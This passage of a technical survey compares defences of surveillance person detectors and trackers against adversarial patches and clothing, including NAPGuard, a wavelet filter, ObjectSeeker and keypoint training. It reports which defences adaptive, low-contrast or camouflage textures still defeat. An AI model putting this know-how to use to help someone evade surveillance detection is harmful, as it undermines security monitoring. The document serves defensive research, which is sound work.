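| Attack on Faster R-CNN | Did the attacker account for NAPGuard? | AP without NAPGuard | AP with NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many patches (Zheng and colleagues) | no | 46.4% | 85.8% |
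| 2019 patch (Li and colleagues) | yes | 37.3% | 47.0% |
| 2019 patch, adversarially trained detector (Zhang and colleagues) | yes | 55.5% | 82.1% |
| Whole-garment texture (Li and colleagues) | yes | 0.2% | 2.2% |

NAPGuard recovered 39 points when the attacker did not account for it, but only 10 when the attacker did. It helped again when added to an adversarially trained detector, probably because a pattern that fools both has to meet conflicting requirements. It did almost nothing against attacks that used whole garments.

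Zheng and colleagues found that PAD held up well under adaptive attack, while SAC was easy to bypass. They attribute PAD's resistance to the complexity of its segmentation model, which makes it hard to calculate how changing a pixel would affect the outcome. This is weak assurance, because an attack that failed for this reason might succeed with a better method of approximation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in a 2018 paper, which Zheng and colleagues cite, that defences of this kind give a false sense of security.

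Definitions of a successful attack vary as much between tests of defences as between tests of attacks. *DisPatch* (2025), which removes patches with an image-generating model, reports a trial on 600 frames of people wearing a printed patch. The trial counted an attack as successful unless a detection box overlapped the person well and had a confidence above 0.9. A person detected at 0.85 would count as hidden, although most systems would report them. Its attack success rates therefore can't be compared with rates based on a threshold of 0.5.

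Small cameras with their own processors have little spare computing power, so *PatchBlock* (2026) cleans the picture on the device's CPU while the detector runs on the GPU. The person-detection test used YOLOv4, released in 2020, so it would need repeating on a current detector.

### Patterns that cover the whole garment

A program trained to find rectangular patches has nothing to outline when an adversarial texture covers the whole garment, because there is no edge between the texture and normal-looking clothing. Even if the program marks the texture correctly, removing the texture also removes most of the person.

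Zhang and colleagues look for the texture's strong contrasts instead of its outline. Their defence uses a wavelet transform, which measures how sharply brightness changes at different scales. It takes each block of four pixels, with brightness $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, and calculates

$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c).$$

The program measures how brightness changes horizontally, vertically and diagonally. If the left pixels of a striped shirt have a brightness of 0.1 and the right ones 0.9, the horizontal change, $D^h$, is 0.8. On a plain jacket with values of 0.40 and 0.42, it is 0.02. The program repeats the calculation on a half-size copy of the picture to find coarser patterns. It blurs every area where the combined change exceeds a threshold and passes the picture to an adversarially trained detector.

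The program also blurs ordinary striped shirts, but a detector rarely needs the stripes to recognise a person. At coarse scales, however, the program may treat the person's outline as a pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the detector four times, on the original picture and on versions filtered at one, two and three scales, and merge the boxes.

The filter was tested against three adaptive attacks. One used full knowledge of the filter and the detector, another also penalised strong contrasts, and the third limited the pattern's contrast from the start. When the filter protected an ordinary detector, the low-contrast attack did the most damage, reducing AP to 58.8%. When the filter was combined with adversarial training, AP stayed at 88.0% or higher. The table shows the worst result for each type of pattern.

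| Defence of Faster R-CNN | 2019 patch | Adversarial T-shirt | Whole-garment texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only (AdvOD) | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Filter only | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| Both | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

The combination beats either part alone on every pattern, by a wide margin on three of the four. It also seems at least as good as PBCAT on the first and third patterns and about equal on the fourth, although the two teams prepared their images differently. An obvious next step is to put the filter in front of a detector trained with PBCAT. Several researchers worked on both defences, and one of them also helped design the two garment textures, so these results still need independent confirmation.

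Zhang and colleagues justify the combination by proving that faint changes to pixels produce weak wavelet signals, but they wrongly infer that weak wavelet signals must come from faint changes. Dyeing a white jumper black drastically changes every pixel of the jumper but adds almost no contrast within it. Some strong alterations could therefore escape the filter and be larger than any the detector was trained on. The camouflage texture, which uses only four colours, was more effective against the combined defence than the other three patterns.

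The filter's main drawback is that it slows detection. On one graphics card, Faster R-CNN took 22.5 milliseconds per image without the filter and 56.8 with it. A camera recording 25 frames a second allows 40 milliseconds per frame, so the full defence, at about 18 frames a second, would not keep up. Filtering once and running the detector once took 23.3 milliseconds, but lowered AP against the 2019 patch from 88.0% to 78.9%. The test images were only 416 pixels on each side. The defence did not reduce accuracy on the easy pedestrian photographs, but on a more varied collection it lowered a stricter average of AP from 37.4% to 34.9%.

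Zhang and colleagues also report a perfect score on frames from real videos of people in both kinds of adversarial clothing. The clothing was designed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN, which detected almost nobody wearing it. Adversarial training alone scored at least 99%. These results are encouraging for an operator facing a shirt copied from an old paper, but a current detector with no special defence might have done as well, as in Liang and colleagues' test of older shirts.

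### What a certificate guarantees

All these results depend on which attacks researchers tried. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents such a defence against patches that hide objects.

ObjectSeeker draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the picture. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps sides. A line that doesn't cross the patch leaves one side free of it. If enough of the person is on that side, the detector can find them whatever the patch looks like. ObjectSeeker then removes detection boxes that duplicate those from the unmasked picture and merges the rest.

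The guarantee applies to one labelled person in one test image, and to every possible pattern on a single patch of a given size and shape within a given set of positions. It promises a box with the right class that covers more than a share $T$ of the true box:

$$\text{IoA}=\frac{|b_{\text{true}}\cap b_{\text{found}}|}{|b_{\text{true}}|}>T .$$

This is weaker than the usual test of overlap because it doesn't penalise an oversized box. If a reported box of 200 × 200 pixels contains a person's true box of 50 × 100, the IoA is 100% but the IoU is only 12.5%. Such a box can trigger an alarm but could easily mislead a tracker. The proof doesn't rule out false detections elsewhere or show that the person keeps the same track number.

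Certified recall is the share of labelled objects for which the proof of robustness holds. Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker raised it by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points over DetectorGuard, an earlier method. DetectorGuard had certified only about 30% of objects in one dataset and 10% in another, even when the patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object. ObjectSeeker lowered ordinary performance by about 1%.

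A certificate is a test result on labelled images, so a guard can't use it to check whether the person now at the gate is covered. The one-patch guarantee also wouldn't cover two accomplices with a patch each. Xiang and colleagues discuss extending the method to several patches, but Zheng and colleagues note that the computation required then grows exponentially.

A patterned jumper 5 m from the Hikvision camera covers 14,000 pixels, or 0.7% of the frame, so it is small enough for a 1% limit. But a horizontal line that avoids the jumper leaves only the head on one side or the legs on the other, and a vertical line leaves at most an arm. To certify the result, the detector would have to recognise a person from one of these pieces.

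Even with one patch, the method is slow. With 30 lines in each direction, it has to run the detector on 120 masked images as well as the original. Faster R-CNN takes 22.5 milliseconds per image, so each frame takes 2.7 seconds if the images are processed one after another.

Certification also came with a lower measured AP. When Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with one patch per image, ObjectSeeker reached 69.2%, while NutNet and NAPGuard both exceeded 87%. ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds against every permitted patch. NutNet and NAPGuard have no guarantee, and the attack was not adapted to them, so their AP may fall sharply against an attacker who studies the defence.

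Another kind of certificate guarantees a warning instead of a correct prediction. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to cases where the model is wrong even without a patch, or where its predictions change when different parts of the image are masked. The method checks the label a model assigns, so it would need adapting to protect a detector that has to find several people at once.

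### Teaching a tracker about bodies

Researchers have done much less work on defending trackers than on defending detectors. In *SkeleVision* (2022), Das, Peng and Chau tried to strengthen SiamRPN, which follows one chosen person in the same way as SiamRPN++. They reasoned that a tracker that also locates the head, elbows and knees would be harder to mislead with a meaningless pattern.

They trained the tracker to locate 17 body keypoints while it learned to follow people. The training error combines the two tasks,

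$$L=L_{\text{tracking}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{keypoints}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the keypoints. Both tasks share the layers that process the image, so the keypoints influence what the tracker learns. The part that outputs keypoints isn't needed once training is over, so the defence need not slow down tracking.

Das and colleagues attacked the tracker with a computed pattern in the background, similar to Wiyatno and Xu's posters. They used 20 simulated and 38 real videos, and gave the attacker more and more rounds of optimisation. The table shows the average IoU between the tracker's box and the person, with $\lambda$ at 0.2.

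| Videos and attack | Trained on tracking only | Trained on keypoints too |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no attack | 69.5% | 69.6% |
| Simulated, 10 rounds | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Simulated, 100 rounds | 26.6% | 28.2% |
| Simulated, 1,000 rounds | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Real, no attack | 69.4% | 68.6% |
| Real, 10 rounds | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| Real, 100 rounds | 44.9% | 52.5% |
| Real, 200 rounds | 45.4% | 47.7% |

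The keypoints improved the results in every row with an attack, but usually by only a few points. In the simulated videos, the advantage had almost disappeared after 1,000 rounds. Das and colleagues conclude that the training makes an attack require more computation, which is fair, but a determined attacker only has to compute a poster once. With $\lambda$ at 1, the trained tracker did worse than the original from 200 rounds on. They compared values of $\lambda$ on the same videos they used to report success, so $\lambda = 0.2$ may not be the best choice elsewhere.

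The attack on the real videos was also unrealistically strong. The pattern filled most of the frame around the person, and Das and colleagues added it digitally. The experiment doesn't test whether keypoints would stop a tracker from swapping two people's identity numbers, since SiamRPN follows only one person.

Making the appearance comparison more robust, perhaps with adversarial training like PBCAT's, may do little to protect multi-person trackers where people cross paths. Lin and colleagues' Tracklet-Switch attack worked almost as well without the part that targets appearance.

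Changing when the tracker relies on appearance might help more. The tracker could stop updating its appearance records while two boxes overlap, then use the older records to tell the people apart once they separate. It could also mark the track numbers as uncertain when the totals for keeping and exchanging them are close, as in the earlier example (0.77 and 0.73). But in a dense crowd, most people overlap someone at some point, so many tracks would be marked uncertain. Bouzidi and colleagues tried random filtering of the frames as a defence against FADE, but nobody has tested it against an attacker who expects it.

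### False alarms from a consistency check

A wrong match often leaves traces, such as a tracked person who appears to change clothes between two frames or move faster than anyone could run. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious switches and broken tracks over time. They don't report testing such a check, but simple arithmetic shows how accurate it would have to be.

Suppose a program compares each tracked person's appearance with an older record and wrongly flags 0.1% of frames. A camera at 25 frames a second records 2.16 million frames a day, so if somebody is always in view, the program wrongly flags 2,160 of those frames.

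Waiting for several flagged frames in a row should reduce the false alarms. If the errors were independent, five in a row would happen about once in a million years. In reality, a shadow that confuses the program in one frame is usually still there in the next. Let $r$ be the chance that a false flag continues into the next frame. The number of false alarms a day is then

$$N=F f\,(1-r)\,r^{\,m-1},$$

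where $F$ is the number of frames, $f$ the share flagged and $m$ the number of consecutive flags required. With $r$ at 0.8, the result is as follows.

| Consecutive flagged frames required | Delay | False alarms a day, one camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 432 |
| 5 | 0.2 s | 177 |
| 13 | 0.5 s | 30 |
| 25 | 1 s | 2 |

Two false alarms a day per camera would add up to about 200 a day at a site with 100 cameras. If a real attack happened there once a month, staff would dismiss about 6,000 false alarms for every genuine one, and they would probably miss the genuine one too. A better use for the flag might be to mark the track in the archive, so that an investigator knows not to trust the identity after that moment.

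Waiting also gives the tracker time to learn the wrong person's appearance, so the check needs a copy of the record from before the suspected switch.

### Checks that don't depend on one detector

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning, but they don't test this idea either. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the miss rates from Zhu, Zeng and colleagues' filmed trials give a rough idea of how well it would work.

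| Clothing | Exactly one detector finds the person | Neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 1% |
| Designed to fool both | 47% | 39% |

Disagreement is more common under attack but also frequent without one. A rule that flagged every disagreement would flag almost one in five images of an ordinary person, so it too would need a longer pattern before flagging anything.

A second camera on the same area might detect a person from behind when the first misses them from the front, because Huang and colleagues' adversarial clothing nearly stopped working at some rear angles. It could also help the tracker separate two people who overlap in one view. The operator has to buy the extra camera, synchronise it with the first and work out which points in the two pictures correspond.

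Motion detection compares the picture with the empty background and reports anything large enough that moves, without having to recognise it as a person. The bold pattern on an adversarial shirt doesn't make the wearer look any more like an empty corridor. The system could raise an alert when something the size of a person moves for a second or more and the person detector reports nobody.

This requires little computing power and would suit a warehouse that should be empty at night. In a street, headlights, dogs and swaying branches would set it off constantly. It can also miss people who move slowly, as in Kidane's test. It is therefore better used alongside a person detector than in place of one.

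### How much of the system the tests included

Dela Cruz and colleagues describe defences for surveillance as fragmented, and the published tests support that description. None of the defences discussed here has a published test on a complete system, from the camera to the operator.

| Defence | Most realistic test | Did it include a tracker? | Did it include alerts or operators? |
|---|---|---|---|
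| PBCAT | Four videos of people in adversarial clothing, without figures | no | no |
| Wavelet filter with adversarial training | 192 video frames for each of two kinds of clothing | no | no |
| NAPGuard, PAD and NutNet | 540 frames of printed patches, filmed with a phone | no | no |
| ObjectSeeker | Patches added to photographs | no | no |
| Training on keypoints | Digitally altered videos | yes, for one person | no |
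| Filters against FADE | Digitally altered videos | yes, for many people | no |

Testing a detector without its tracker could make a defence look less useful than it is. Suppose adversarial clothing makes a detector miss a person in 90% of frames and a defence reduces that to 60%. If the misses are independent, the chance of a 30-frame gap during a 20-second walk falls from 94% to about 1 in 20,000, so a tracker that tolerates shorter gaps would almost never delete the track.

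Real misses come in clusters, so the improvement would be smaller, and it could disappear if the defence mainly helped in frames where the detector already found the person occasionally. A tester would have to run the defended detector and the tracker together on continuous video, with clothing designed against both, and measure the longest gap to find out.
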